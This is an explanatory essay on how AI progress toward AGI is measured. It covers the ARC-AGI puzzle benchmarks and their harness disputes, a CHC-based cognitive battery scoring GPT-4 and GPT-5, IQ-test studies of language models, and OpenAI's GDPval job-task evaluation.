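OpenAI told ARC Prize that it had trained the o3 preview on 75% of the public training set, or about 300 of its 400 puzzles. The rules allowed this, since Chollet had published the puzzles partly so that developers could familiarise their systems with the basic concepts. But ARC Prize had no version without this training to compare it with, so it couldn't tell how much of the improvement over GPT-4o came from the training.

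OpenAI said it hadn't trained the version of o3 it released in April 2025 directly on ARC puzzles, though some indirect exposure was likely. In ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025), the model scored 41% at its low reasoning setting and 53% at medium. At the high setting it answered only 37 of the 100 puzzles. It got 82% of those right, but it tended to return answers to the easier puzzles first, so ARC Prize left the result off its leaderboard.

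Nobody can show that the missing ARC training accounts for the whole gap between 53% and 75.7%, because the public o3 was a different model. It used less computing power per question, it could handle images, and OpenAI had tuned it for conversation. But 53% is more than ten times GPT-4o's score, so most of the progress since GPT-4o doesn't seem to depend on the special training or the enormous budget.

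### Chollet's explanation

Chollet thought that GPT-4 and its predecessors stored millions of small programs learned from human text, and that a prompt retrieved one of them. This works for familiar tasks, but the puzzle above needs a new combination of programs. A model may know how to draw a line, check for an overlap and recolour a shape, but still fail to combine these steps into the rule this puzzle requires.

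He suggested that o3 could do the assembling. He thought it searched through many possible chains of thought, each a set of plain-language instructions for solving the puzzle, while a second model evaluated which were promising. He compared this to AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, which explores possible sequences of moves before it plays.

The idea that o3 ran a search guided by a second model was a conjecture. Chollet wrote that outsiders could "only speculate" about how o3 worked, and ARC Prize still called such explanations speculative the following April. The scores support only a weaker claim, that models which work through intermediate steps do far better on these puzzles than models which answer at once.

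Chollet called the result a breakthrough but didn't think o3 was AGI. Even with 1,024 samples, it failed about 9% of the public puzzles, including some that people find very easy. Early tests suggested it might score under 30% on the next version of the test, where he expected a smart person to score over 95%. ARC Prize noted that a large ensemble of specialised programs from its competition, which used little compute, could score 81% on the private puzzles. Nobody considered those programs AGI, which is a good reason not to treat a score in the 80s as proof of AGI.

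### The second version

ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, uses the same kind of grids, but its rules involve more steps and often interact. People need about 300 seconds on average for one of its puzzles, compared with 30 seconds for the first version, according to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026).

ARC Prize tried the puzzles on more than 400 untrained people, most of them at sessions in San Diego, according to the acknowledgements of *ARC-AGI-2* (2025). Between two and ten people attempted each puzzle, and ARC Prize kept only the puzzles that at least two of them had solved. On that basis it says that humans can solve 100% of ARC-AGI-2, although the average score was about 60%, well short of the 95% Chollet expected from a smart person.

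The public version of o3 scored 53% on the first version of the test and 2.9% on the second (later listed as 3.0% on ARC Prize's leaderboard). GPT-5 did better that August but also scored much lower on the second version than on the first.

| Model | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|
| o3 (released), medium setting, April 2025 | 53% | 3.0% |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | about 66% | about 10% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, 2026 | above 90% | above 90% |
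| Claude Opus 5, July 2026 | 97.5% | 90.4% |

The figures for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol come from Alberto's *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, and those for Anthropic's Opus 5 come from The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*.

Part of the rise came from better software around the models. In late 2025, Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 31% on ARC-AGI-2 at $0.81 per puzzle. With software from the company Poetiq that made it repeatedly check and revise its work, the same model scored 54% at $31 per puzzle.

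Another part may have come from familiarity with ARC itself. Models receive the puzzles as grids of numbers, and ARC Prize's prompt mentions neither ARC nor colours. Yet Gemini 3 Deep Think, a version of Gemini 3 that reasons for longer, wrote in its working that 3 was green and 6 was magenta, as in ARC's colour code. Chollet and colleagues took this as strong evidence that the model had seen a lot of ARC data.

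Practice on the public puzzles can help a model solve the private ones, even if it has never seen them, because the two sets are so similar. Chollet and colleagues couldn't tell whether developers had given models this practice deliberately or how many points it added. A score of 90% in 2026 therefore doesn't simply show the opposite of what GPT-4's near-zero score showed, because the models have probably seen this type of puzzle before, even though the individual puzzles are new to them. *PotARCin* (2026) examines a related doubt about the first version of the test, which is whether a model that produces the right grid has learned a rule it can reuse in closely related cases.

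### The third version and GPT-6 Astra

ARC Prize dropped the paired examples in ARC-AGI-3, which it released in March 2026. It consists of 135 small games without instructions, and a player has to discover both the rules and the goal by trying things. Solving a level isn't enough for full marks, because the score also depends on how many actions the player takes. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* gives the rule as

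level score = (human actions / AI actions)², up to a maximum of 1.

A model that needs 100 actions where the human benchmark is 10 therefore earns 1%, not 10%. At launch, the second-best of ten first-time players set the benchmark, which made it demanding. People solved every game, but OpenAI later estimated from the logs that the average tester would have scored 48% on the public games.

The best model scored 0.37% when the test launched. GPT-5.6 Sol then reached 7.8%, and Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2% in July 2026. OpenAI objected that the test conditions had held GPT-5.6 Sol back. ARC Prize's harness discarded the model's private reasoning after each move, so it had to work out the game again on every turn. In long games, the harness also deleted the oldest part of the record.

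OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a rerun on the public games. The score rose from 13.3% to 38.3% when the company let the model keep its reasoning and summarise old material instead of losing it. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet accepted much of the complaint. He still ruled out software made for the benchmark, but considered general settings fair if every customer could use them and the tester reported them clearly.

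On the day OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, ARC Prize published results for it under two memory setups. Astra's best score was 62.7% with the standard harness, which passes on only the notes the model saves, and 99.9% with OpenAI's own memory features. The second run was also cheaper, at about $19,000 instead of $26,000. With those features, Astra scored 96.7% even with its reasoning effort set to "none", so on this test the memory setup affected its score more than reasoning effort did.

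Which score to use depends on the comparison. The standard harness is better for comparing companies because it gives every model the same conditions. According to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, many reports, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. The 7.8% came from the standard harness, so the like-for-like comparison was with 62.7%. For a comparison with people, the 99.9% seems fairer, because a person playing a game doesn't forget her reasoning after every move.

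ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra, with OpenAI's memory features and the highest reasoning effort, used fewer actions than the median successful player on 96% of levels. ARC Prize had expected people to stay ahead on this measure. It called the result a major milestone but did not call Astra an AGI, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals and are much simpler than the real world.

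### Do the puzzles test reasoning or the reading of grids?

People see an ARC puzzle as a picture, but GPT-4 received it as rows of digits. A vertical line, obvious in the picture, becomes a digit repeated at the same position in every row, with many other digits in between. GPT-4 may therefore have failed because it couldn't see the shapes, rather than because it couldn't work out the rule. Some researchers believe perception is the main difficulty, and one paper that ARC Prize commended in 2025 is titled "ARC-AGI is a Vision Problem!"

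ConceptARC, by Arseny Moskvichev, Victor Odouard and Melanie Mitchell, is a set of simpler grid puzzles. Each group of puzzles varies a single idea, such as inside and outside, so a solver who has grasped the idea should get most of the group right. People solved about 91% of the puzzles, and GPT-4 solved no more than about a third. When Mitchell and her colleagues later gave a version of GPT-4 the puzzles as images, it did worse than the text version. This is evidence against the idea that GPT-4 failed only because it received the puzzles as text, but it is inconclusive because the model may also have been poor at reading images.

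The evidence is clearer for o3. The preview version, a text-only model, solved three-quarters of the puzzles, so the text format doesn't make them impossible. The public o3 scored 53% on one set of grids and 3% on a later set in the same format. Some of the later grids may be harder to read, but that probably doesn't explain so large a drop. The later set's more complicated rules are a better explanation.

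ARC Prize points to a similar contrast in ARC-AGI-3. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a familiar game with hand-built software, and 0% on an unfamiliar one. According to The Decoder, this shows that the model could perceive the games. But the software may have helped with perception as well as strategy, which weakens the argument.

A broader version of the objection is harder to answer. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) warns that ARC may measure aptitude for one class of puzzle instead of general intelligence. Results from very small systems support this. The Tiny Recursive Model, with 7 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), scored 45% on ARC-AGI-1, between the released o3's results at low and medium reasoning. CompressARC, which has 76,000 parameters and no training before it is given a puzzle, solved 20%, four times as many as GPT-4o. By Chollet's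 definition, CompressARC learns from remarkably little experience, but it can only solve grid puzzles.

Chollet acknowledged in 2019 that he hadn't established the test's validity, meaning whether success on it predicts success at anything else. Results from another set of puzzle games give some reason to doubt that it does. Claude Opus 5 improved much less over its predecessor on Witness, a private benchmark by Guanghan Ning, than it did on ARC-AGI-3. The Decoder reported that it did well when a game used common mechanics but scored below the older model when a game combined them in a less familiar way. Ning thinks this is consistent with the model having been trained on similar games, though his test can't show what Anthropic trained it on.

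### Does each new version move the goal?

AI researchers have long complained that whenever a machine does something that was supposed to need intelligence, critics decide it didn't need intelligence after all. ARC Prize seems open to the same charge. After models mastered the first version of its test, it produced a second and then a third, and it is now considering a fourth that might test open-ended innovation.

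In 2019, Chollet answered the general complaint by arguing that a chess program's victories reflect the intelligence of the people who wrote it, so chess was never the right goal for AI. He held that no single task demonstrates intelligence unless the task is to learn new skills across a broad range.

This reply works well for chess but is less convincing for ARC, which Chollet designed to be as close as possible to that exceptional task. In 2019, he proposed that a program that scored at human level on ARC could learn, from a few demonstrations, a wide range of tasks that normally require human-level fluid intelligence, the ability to reason about unfamiliar problems. He called this claim highly speculative. By December 2024, he was claiming less for a high score, describing ARC-AGI-1 as a research tool and not an "acid test for AGI".

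ARC Prize had been working on ARC-AGI-2 since 2022, before GPT-4's release, so Chollet did not design the second version to deprive o3 of its success. He predicted that o3 would struggle with it in the same article that announced o3's breakthrough, and he had written in 2019 that he intended to keep adding puzzles. ARC Prize said from the start that a near-perfect score on the third version wouldn't prove AGI. Semafor's headline, *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives*, was bolder, but the article reported only Chollet's claim that a rapid rise in scores would represent real progress. When the rise came, ARC Prize described it in much the same terms.

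No version of the test has a pass mark for AGI. ARC Prize now defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can, and Chollet has said it will have arrived when nobody can devise tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI. A low score on one set of puzzles is enough to show that a model hasn't reached this standard, so GPT-4's near-zero score counted against calling it an AGI in this sense. o3's 87.5% only removed one reason for not calling it an AGI, because even a perfect score can't show that a model has reached the standard.

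## How did a battery of human cognitive tests put GPT-4 at 27% and GPT-5 at 57% of AGI?

ARC-AGI tests how well a model reasons about unfamiliar puzzles, but not whether it can follow a film or remember yesterday's conversation. In October 2025, Dan Hendrycks, who directs the non-profit Center for AI Safety, and 32 co-authors tried to cover all of these abilities in *A Definition of AGI*. They defined AGI as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and strong as those of a well-educated adult, and measured those abilities with tasks worth 100 points in total. GPT-4 earned 27 points and GPT-5 earned 57.

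The co-authors included the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio, the economist Erik Brynjolfsson, and Gary Marcus, who had rejected the 2023 claims that AGI was already here.

### The theory behind the battery

Hendrycks and his co-authors took their list of abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory, a classification of human mental abilities named after the psychologists Raymond Cattell, John Horn and John Carroll. Psychologists developed it by giving many tests to large groups of people and using a statistical method called factor analysis to find which scores rise and fall together. If people who are good at repeating a string of digits also tend to be good at repeating letters, but are no better than average at rotating shapes in their heads, then the digit and letter tests probably draw on the same ability and the shape test on a different one.

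The theory draws on more than a century of such studies and groups many narrow abilities, such as memory span and reading speed, into broad ones, such as working memory. Most major intelligence tests that psychologists give one-on-one have followed this scheme since the late 1990s or 2000s, whether or not their publishers mention it.

Hendrycks and colleagues call CHC "the most empirically validated model of human cognition". One of them, Kevin McGrew, is a leading developer of the theory, so their assessment is not neutral, but the theory has influenced human testing.

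### How a model earns points

The battery has ten domains worth 10 points each, and most of them are close to one of CHC's broad abilities. Hendrycks and his co-authors divided each domain into parts, usually worth between 1 and 4 points, and wrote sample tasks for each part. The table shows sample tasks from four domains, with the points each model earned for the corresponding part.

| Domain | Sample task | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
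|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | Some Pringles have gone mouldy in the can. Mary takes it off the shelf to the cashier. Is she likely to know about the mould? | 0 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| Working memory | Start with the list 10, 20, 30. Add 40 to the end, then reverse the list. | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| Hearing | Do the made-up words "tref" and "gref" rhyme? | 0 of 1 | 0 of 1 |
| Speed | Close all the tabs in a browser window with the mouse, one by one. | 0 of 1 | 0 of 1 |

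A model generally earns points by reaching a pass mark, and a score just below it earns nothing. It earns the 2 points for deduction if it matches the human score of 86% on LogiQA 2.0, a set of logic questions. The induction test is Raven's Progressive Matrices, in which the test-taker finds the missing piece of a pattern. A model earns 1 point if it reaches the 50th percentile of human scores, or 2 points in total if it reaches the 90th. It takes the test once in words and once in pictures, so it can earn up to 4 points.

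Some parts are much easier to pass than others. A model gets full marks for history if it earns the top grade in two of four Advanced Placement (AP) exams, which American students take at the end of high school. To get the 2 points for visual reasoning, it has to score above 80% on all five listed benchmarks, including one on reading clock faces.

The standard is also higher than "a well-educated adult" suggests. A top AP grade puts a student at roughly the 80th percentile or above among those who take the exam, and full marks in mathematics require competition-level algebra and multivariable calculus. Hendrycks and colleagues explain that 100% represents mastery of everything on the list, not just a college degree. They give scores for two models but not for any person, so we don't know what a typical graduate would get. It would probably be well below 100%, so GPT-5's 57% doesn't mean that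 it can do 57% of what a graduate can.

### Where the 30 extra points came from

| Domain | What it covers | GPT-4 | GPT-5 | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Common sense, science, social science, history, culture | 8 | 9 | 1 |
| Reading and writing | Letters, comprehension, composition, proofreading | 6 | 10 | 4 |
| Mathematics | Arithmetic, algebra, geometry, probability, calculus | 4 | 10 | 6 |
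| On-the-spot reasoning | Logic, finding rules, other people's beliefs, planning | 0 | 7 | 7 |
| Working memory | Holding and changing information in the mind | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Long-term memory storage | Learning new things and keeping them | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Recalling knowledge fluently and accurately | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Visual processing | Understanding and producing images and video | 0 | 4 | 4 |
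| Auditory processing | Speech, rhythm and music | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Speed | Doing simple tasks quickly | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Total | | 27 | 57 | 30 |

The largest gain was in reasoning. GPT-5 earned full marks for deduction, planning and understanding other people's beliefs, and half marks for induction. It scored zero for adaptation, which uses a card-sorting test. The examiner tells the test-taker only whether each choice is right or wrong, and changes the sorting rule without warning.

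GPT-4's zero for reasoning can be consistent with the "undeniable evidence" of reasoning that Bubeck saw in its repaired unicorn, because a model could reason to some extent and still miss the pass marks. On induction, the zero means that GPT-4 did worse than the median person, but on deduction it may mean only that GPT-4 fell short of the 86% pass mark. For instance, its 82.7% on Wu and colleagues' altered logic problems would have failed.

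In mathematics, GPT-4 got full marks for arithmetic, half marks for algebra and probability, and none for geometry or calculus, while GPT-5 got full marks in all five. The gain in reading and writing came mostly from tasks that require close attention to text. GPT-4 had trouble with long documents and proofreading, and it processed words in chunks rather than letter by letter, which made it hard to count the r's in "raspberry".

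Ten of the 30 points GPT-5 gained over GPT-4 came from sight and hearing. The GPT-4 that Hendrycks and his co-authors assessed handled only text, so it could not earn any of the 20 points in these two domains. GPT-5's extra 2 points for working memory also came from tasks with images or a mixture of images, sounds and text. On the other eight domains alone, GPT-4 would score 34% and GPT-5 59%, a gain of 25 percentage points instead of 30.

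How much these points reflect general intelligence is debatable. A blind person would lose most of the points for vision, and nobody would conclude that she was less generally intelligent. GPT-5 earned 4 of its 6 points for hearing by transcribing clear and noisy speech about as accurately as people do. A dictation program that could do nothing else would earn the same 4 points, as many as a model can earn for deduction, planning and adaptation combined.

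GPT-5 may have improved on GPT-4 even in domains where its score did not rise. In memory retrieval, both models earned 4 of the 6 points for producing ideas and words quickly, but none of the 4 for avoiding invented answers. One sample question is about Napoleon's key strategy in a South African campaign that never took place. To earn these points, a model must give false answers to fewer than 5% of the questions in a factual test called SimpleQA. A model that cut its rate of false answers from 40% to 10% would be far more reliable but would still earn none of these points.

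On speed, both models earned points for reading, writing and simple arithmetic, but none for the other seven tasks, such as reacting to a flash of colour. GPT-4 couldn't do the tasks that involved images or sound, and GPT-5 was too slow. The long chains of steps that help a reasoning model with logic can lower its speed score, because thinking time counts against it.

### Why the first version said 58%

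Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-5 a score of 58% in the first version of their paper and 57% in later versions. The change looks like the correction of an addition error rather than a new judgement about GPT-5. The first version's summary table listed 5 points for working memory, but its detailed table listed 2 for text, 0 for sound, 1 for images and 1 for mixed tasks, which add up to 4. Using 4 points instead of 5 lowers the total score to 57%.

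A single point is small compared with the uncertainty in the grading. People grade models by hand against the battery's task descriptions, using the best benchmarks available at the time, and Hendrycks and his co-authors accept that different graders could reach different scores. They published the points for each part but not the answers or test results behind them, and didn't report how closely two independent graders would agree.

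The team used human graders because a model's training data may include the questions in a fixed benchmark, as Bubeck suspected with GPT-4, and a grader can rephrase the questions or write new ones. For the induction test, the team used two sets of Raven's puzzles that it had not published.

Because of the pass marks, a borderline judgement can move the total by 2 points or more. In visual perception, for example, a model gets 2 points if it is proficient at one of five tasks and 4 only if it is proficient at all five. A few such judgements could move GPT-5's score from 57% to a little above 60% or a little above 50%, but they are unlikely to account for the 30-point gap between the two models.

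### The zero for long-term memory

Memory storage is the only domain in which both models scored zero. In a typical test, the examiner gives the model new information, takes it through the equivalent of 48 hours of other experiences, and then asks about the information in a new session. The model might have to recite a phone number, retell the plot of a 3,000-word story, name a person from their voice, or use a cipher it was taught. Most people can do much of this without trying. A language model's parameters normally stay fixed after training, so it retains nothing from a conversation once the session ends unless other software keeps a record.

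Users may not notice this, because a model can often use a strength to compensate for a weakness. Hendrycks and colleagues call these workarounds "capability contortions" and give two main examples.

One is a long context window, which lets a model take in a large amount of text at once. A programmer can paste an entire codebase into the prompt, and the model will seem to know the project. But processing the text takes computing power every time, too much text can overload the model's attention, and the method fails when a task builds up context over days or weeks.

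The other example is web search, which lets a model look up facts that it would otherwise get wrong. A search engine can find facts about Napoleon's campaigns, but not what a user told the model last Tuesday. Models can also search a user's private documents, though Hendrycks and his co-authors don't consider this a substitute for learning from experience. They suggest that real long-term memory might be a module that keeps adjusting the model's parameters. *From Checklists to Clusters* (Reynolds, 2025) similarly describes long context and external retrieval as ways to fake persistence.

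Memory features in products are harder to classify. ChatGPT can save notes about a user and consult them in later conversations, which would probably let it recall a phone number or follow a standing instruction to use the Oxford comma, one of the sample tasks. The examiner must disable external tools such as web search for this domain, but the instructions don't make clear whether a product's built-in memory is an external tool.

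There is a good argument for leaving a model's notes out of the test. A psychologist testing someone's memory would not let them use a notebook, and Hendrycks and his co-authors want to know whether a model has the underlying ability, not whether it can compensate for lacking it. However, the examiner sees only the answers, and a model with good notes could give the right ones. Burnell and colleagues at DeepMind would test the whole system, including its built-in tools, so the notes would seem to count under their rule.

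The battery is not entirely consistent about such tools either. It allows web search for questions about current affairs. GPT-5 also ran in ChatGPT's "Auto" mode, and ChatGPT probably used other models to speak and make pictures. If so, some of GPT-5's points for hearing and vision came from other parts of the product, and there seems to be little reason to treat the product's memory differently. Counting that memory would add at most 10 points to GPT-5's score, raising it to 67%.

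### Language models on a human IQ test

A year before the AGI Score, *The Cognitive Capabilities of Generative AI* (Galatzer-Levy, Munday and colleagues, 2024) tested language models on most of the Wechsler Adult Intelligence Scale (WAIS-IV), a standard IQ test. The study covered ten models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and only the six that could take images were given the visual parts. Two clinical psychologists marked the answers and compared them with the results of people aged 25 to 29. On each part of the test, the average score is 100, and about two-thirds of people score between 85 and 115.

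| Model | Verbal comprehension | Working memory | Perceptual reasoning (visual) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 136 (99th percentile) | 150 (above 99.9th) | 50 (below 0.1th) |
| GPT-4o | 141 (99.7th) | 150 (above 99.9th) | 58 (0.3th) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 145 (99.9th) | 145 (99.9th) | 81 (10th) |

The verbal part covered vocabulary, general knowledge and questions such as how a kite and an aeroplane are alike. The visual part involved completing patterns, choosing the pieces that make up a shape, balancing pictured scales and spotting what is missing from an image. GPT-4 Turbo scored 86 points lower on the visual part than on the verbal part, a gap seen in only about 0.2% of the test's reference sample. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best on the visual part, but 90% of people would score higher.

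The researchers couldn't calculate an overall IQ for any of the models because this requires tests of processing speed, and they saw no way to compare the models fairly with people on those tests. They also left out a test that involves arranging physical blocks.

The working memory scores are probably too generous. In the digit span test, a person hears a string of numbers once and has to repeat it from memory, forwards or backwards. A model still has the numbers in its prompt when it answers, which is more like reading them off a card. Galatzer-Levy and colleagues acknowledged that turning the tests into text gave the models this kind of advantage.

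On the WAIS-IV, GPT-4 Turbo's working memory was better than that of 99.9% of people, but on the AGI Score, GPT-4 got only 2 out of 10 points for working memory. The models were slightly different, but most of the difference in results comes from the tasks. The WAIS-IV tested the models on strings of numbers and letters and on arithmetic problems, all as text. On the AGI Score, text was worth only 2 of the 10 points, and GPT-4 got both. The other 8 were for remembering sounds, images and combinations of the two.

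Some visual scores rose quickly. Claude 3.5 Sonnet reached the 25th percentile at completing patterns and the 50th at balancing scales, while its predecessor, Claude 3 Opus, had been at the 0.1th percentile on both. Scores for spotting what was missing from a picture showed no such improvement. For at least some visual tasks, then, a low score in 2024 was a poor guide to what the next model could do.

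### Does a human test measure the same thing in a machine?

A psychologist can learn a lot about a person from a short intelligence test because people's scores on different mental tasks tend to go together. Someone who does well on vocabulary, for example, will probably do fairly well on patterns. In the WAIS-IV study, the models' verbal and working memory scores also went together, but the pattern did not hold when Galatzer-Levy and colleagues added the visual scores. This is only modest evidence because the study tested so few models, but it suggests that an examiner has to test each of a model's abilities directly.

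The AGI Score tests each ability separately and gives all ten domains the same weight. In people, reasoning tests predict performance on other mental tests so well that one could argue for giving reasoning more weight. Hendrycks and colleagues weighted the domains equally because they didn't want to assume that reasoning tests are as predictive for AI.

Reynolds objects that weighting the ten abilities equally treats intelligence as a flat checklist. A system that scored 90% for speed and zero for memory storage would get 9 points, but he doubts that a system unable to retain anything between sessions is generally intelligent. He also objects that examiners test a system once and then score it. Hendrycks and his co-authors concede much of the point about weights. They note that a system with no long-term memory could have an AGI Score of 90% and still suffer from a kind of amnesia, and they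 recommend reporting all ten scores alongside the total. Other ways of combining these scores give very different totals. Fourati's *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) uses the same ten scores and puts GPT-5 at 24%.

Psychologists also disagree about CHC itself. Carroll put a single general ability at the top of his scheme, while Horn doubted it existed. Hendrycks and his co-authors refer readers to two 2019 critiques, one by John Wasserman and one by Gary Canivez and Eric Youngstrom.

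This dispute probably matters less for the AGI Score than for human testing. If CHC groups human abilities wrongly, the battery still covers a wide range of tasks, but the grouping affects how much each task counts. For example, CHC treats the speed of simple mental work and the speed of reactions as separate broad abilities, but the battery combines them in one domain. If each had its own domain, speed would count for more of the total. That would probably lower GPT-5's score, because it earned only 3 out of 10 points for speed.

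*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* distinguishes CHC from the way it was used to measure AGI. Psychologists developed CHC to describe people, not to produce a particular verdict on GPT-5. But Hendrycks and his co-authors chose how to adapt the tests, how to weight them and where to set the standard for AGI, and they could reasonably have chosen differently. The article also points out that their definition leaves unclear whether performing well when prompted is enough. A model could in principle score 100% without ever starting a task on its own initiative.

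Hendrycks and his co-authors list other limits. The sample tasks are in English and often assume an American background. One, for example, requires knowing the next word after "I'm dreaming of a White". The battery leaves out physical skills and is not meant to predict which jobs AI could automate.

### Scores and batteries since GPT-5

In August 2026, the website for *A Definition of AGI* still gave scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5. Progress on ARC-AGI since GPT-5 would add at most 3 points to the total. Hendrycks and his co-authors relate the earlier ARC puzzles to their induction test and ARC-AGI-3 to their adaptation test. These two tests are worth 5 points together, and GPT-5 already had 2 of them. To get much closer to 100%, a 2026 model would need to improve in other areas, above all memory.

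The main rival battery of 2026 is the framework by Burnell and colleagues at DeepMind, including Isaac Galatzer-Levy, who worked on the WAIS-IV study, and Meredith Ringel Morris, Allan Dafoe and Shane Legg, who co-wrote "Levels of AGI". Its ten faculties don't match the ten domains of the AGI Score. For example, it treats social cognition as a separate faculty, whereas Hendrycks and his co-authors spread social skills over several domains, testing knowledge of other people's beliefs under reasoning and recognition of facial expressions under vision.

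DeepMind's list has no separate faculty for general knowledge, reading and writing, or mathematics. GPT-5 earned 29 of its 57 points in these three domains, so its profile could look quite different under DeepMind's framework. The framework's comparison group would also provide human results, which the AGI Score lacks.

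## How close to human professionals were the same models on tasks taken from real jobs?

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI entirely in terms of work, whereas Hendrycks and his co-authors didn't mean their battery of tests to predict which jobs AI could automate. Under the charter's definition, a model that did most of the work people get paid for could be an AGI even if it couldn't tell whether two made-up words rhyme.

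The charter sets three conditions and leaves each vague. The system must be highly autonomous, which seems to exclude one that needs a lawyer to check every draft, but the charter doesn't specify how much supervision is too much. It must outperform humans, which could mean average workers or the best in the field. And it must do this at most economically valuable work, which could be measured by tasks, hours or wages. Cleaning, building and bedside nursing are all economically valuable, so a system that only works on a computer can't do a large part of that work.

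In the autumn of 2025, two teams published tests that come closer to this definition than puzzles or memory tests do. Graders judged GPT-5's work at least as good as a professional's in 38.8% of comparisons on the first test, but on only 1.7% of projects on the second.

### Exposure and performance

Earlier studies had estimated which jobs language models might affect, without testing the models on the work. In *GPTs are GPTs* (2023), Tyna Eloundou and three co-authors did this for models of GPT-4's class. People and GPT-4 labeled a task as exposed if a language model could at least halve the time it takes without lowering the quality. The paper estimated that about 80% of US workers could have at least a tenth of their tasks affected by language models, and about 19% could have at least half affected.

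These exposure figures are judgements about whether a model could help a person with their tasks, so they could be high even if GPT-4 couldn't finish any of the tasks alone. Measuring its performance requires giving it the tasks and grading the results.

In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) started with more than 6,000 text-based tasks that a language model could plausibly address, then collected over 60,000 evaluations from experienced workers. They found that AI had improved gradually across a broad range of tasks, with little sign of sudden jumps on narrow sets of them. Because the study included only tasks of this kind, it can't show how much of the economy lies outside them.

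### How GDPval works

OpenAI named its test GDPval, after gross domestic product. It covers 44 occupations in the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025, *GDPval*). From each sector, OpenAI chose up to five predominantly digital occupations with the largest total wages. An occupation counted as digital if at least 60% of its tasks, weighted by factors such as importance and frequency, involve no physical work. Total wages depend on how many people do a job as well as on what it pays, so the list includes order clerks and customer service representatives alongside lawyers and financial managers.

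The company then recruited people who did these jobs and had 14 years of experience on average, accepting fewer than one applicant in ten. Each recruit turned a piece of real work into a task with a request, usually some reference files, and a finished piece of work, which OpenAI calls the deliverable. In one task, a concierge at a private golf club in Hawaii uses written instructions and screenshots to write a guide to managing reservations for members' lodgings. In another, a mechanical engineer designs a test bench for a cable-winding system and delivers a 3D model and a slide presentation.

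The full set has 1,320 tasks, 30 for each occupation, and each task went through about five human reviews. OpenAI published 220 of them, five per occupation, and the scores below come from that public set. Patwardhan and colleagues report that a task takes a professional 7 hours on average. Half of the public tasks take 5 hours or less, and the longest takes 100.

To grade the work, an expert from the same occupation looked at the request and reference files, then ranked two or more unlabelled deliverables. Each comparison took over an hour on average. OpenAI ran each model three times on every task and had three experts grade each attempt, for a total of 1,980 comparisons per model. The grading was only partly blind because OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and xAI's Grok sometimes mentioned its own name.

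### Two scores for GPT-5

The main measure is the win-or-tie rate, the share of comparisons in which graders judged the model's work at least as good as the professional's. Sources give two sets of figures for this rate.

| Model | OpenAI's paper and chart | TechCrunch |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 13.7% |
| o3 (high reasoning effort) | 34.1% | – |
| GPT-5 (high reasoning effort) | 38.8% | 40.6% |
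| Claude Opus 4.1 | 47.6% | 49% |

The figures for o3 and GPT-5 in the middle column come from OpenAI's chart, as reproduced in TechRadar's *Claude just beat GPT-5, Gemini, and Grok in real-world job tasks*. The last column comes from TechCrunch's *OpenAI says GPT-5 stacks up to humans*, published the day the test came out. All three of TechCrunch's scores are one to two points higher, which suggests that TechCrunch used an earlier set of results. The paper that Patwardhan and colleagues released that day already gave Claude 47.6%. GPT-5's 38.8% is from the same set of results as that figure, so it is the one to use.

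TechRadar described these numbers as the share of tasks on which the AI did better than the expert, but they include ties. The 12.5% for GPT-4o comes from the paper's cost table, which also lists 35.2% for o3 and 39.0% for GPT-5 and defines all three as wins alone. Wins alone can't exceed wins plus ties on the same comparisons, so the table either also counts ties or uses slightly different data, though the difference is too small to matter here.

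The first version of the paper also claimed that model deliverables matched or beat the experts' in "just over half the tasks". Because 47.6% is less than half, Patwardhan and colleagues changed this to "just under half" in the version for the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR).

A score of exactly 50% would still fall slightly short of parity, because ties count as successes. If two equally good professionals tied on 10% of tasks, each would win 45% and score 55%. However, the models are compared with hand-picked veterans rather than the median skilled adult used in DeepMind's Level 2.

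### What moves the score

Win rates varied widely with the format of the deliverable. The Decoder's *OpenAI says top AI models are reaching expert territory* (2025) reports that Claude Opus 4.1 had a win rate of 14% for plain text, 45% for Excel files, 46% for PDFs and 48% for PowerPoint presentations. GPT-5's win rates were 22% for plain text and 36% for Excel files.

This is surprising for models that learned mainly from text. The Decoder suspects that tidy layout impressed the graders even when the content was no better. OpenAI's finding that Claude excelled in appearance and GPT-5 in accuracy fits this explanation. But the plain-text tasks also come from different occupations, so they may be harder for the models. Plain-text tasks make up a small part of the test, and with more of them GPT-5 would probably have finished ahead of Claude.

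Test conditions also affected the results. OpenAI ran Claude through Anthropic's own app so that it could use a new feature for creating files, while GPT-5 had web search and a tool for running code. Over half of the PDFs GPT-5 made contained stray black squares. When Patwardhan and colleagues told it to convert its files to images and inspect them before submitting, the squares disappeared and its win rate rose by 5 percentage points, more than half of Claude's lead.

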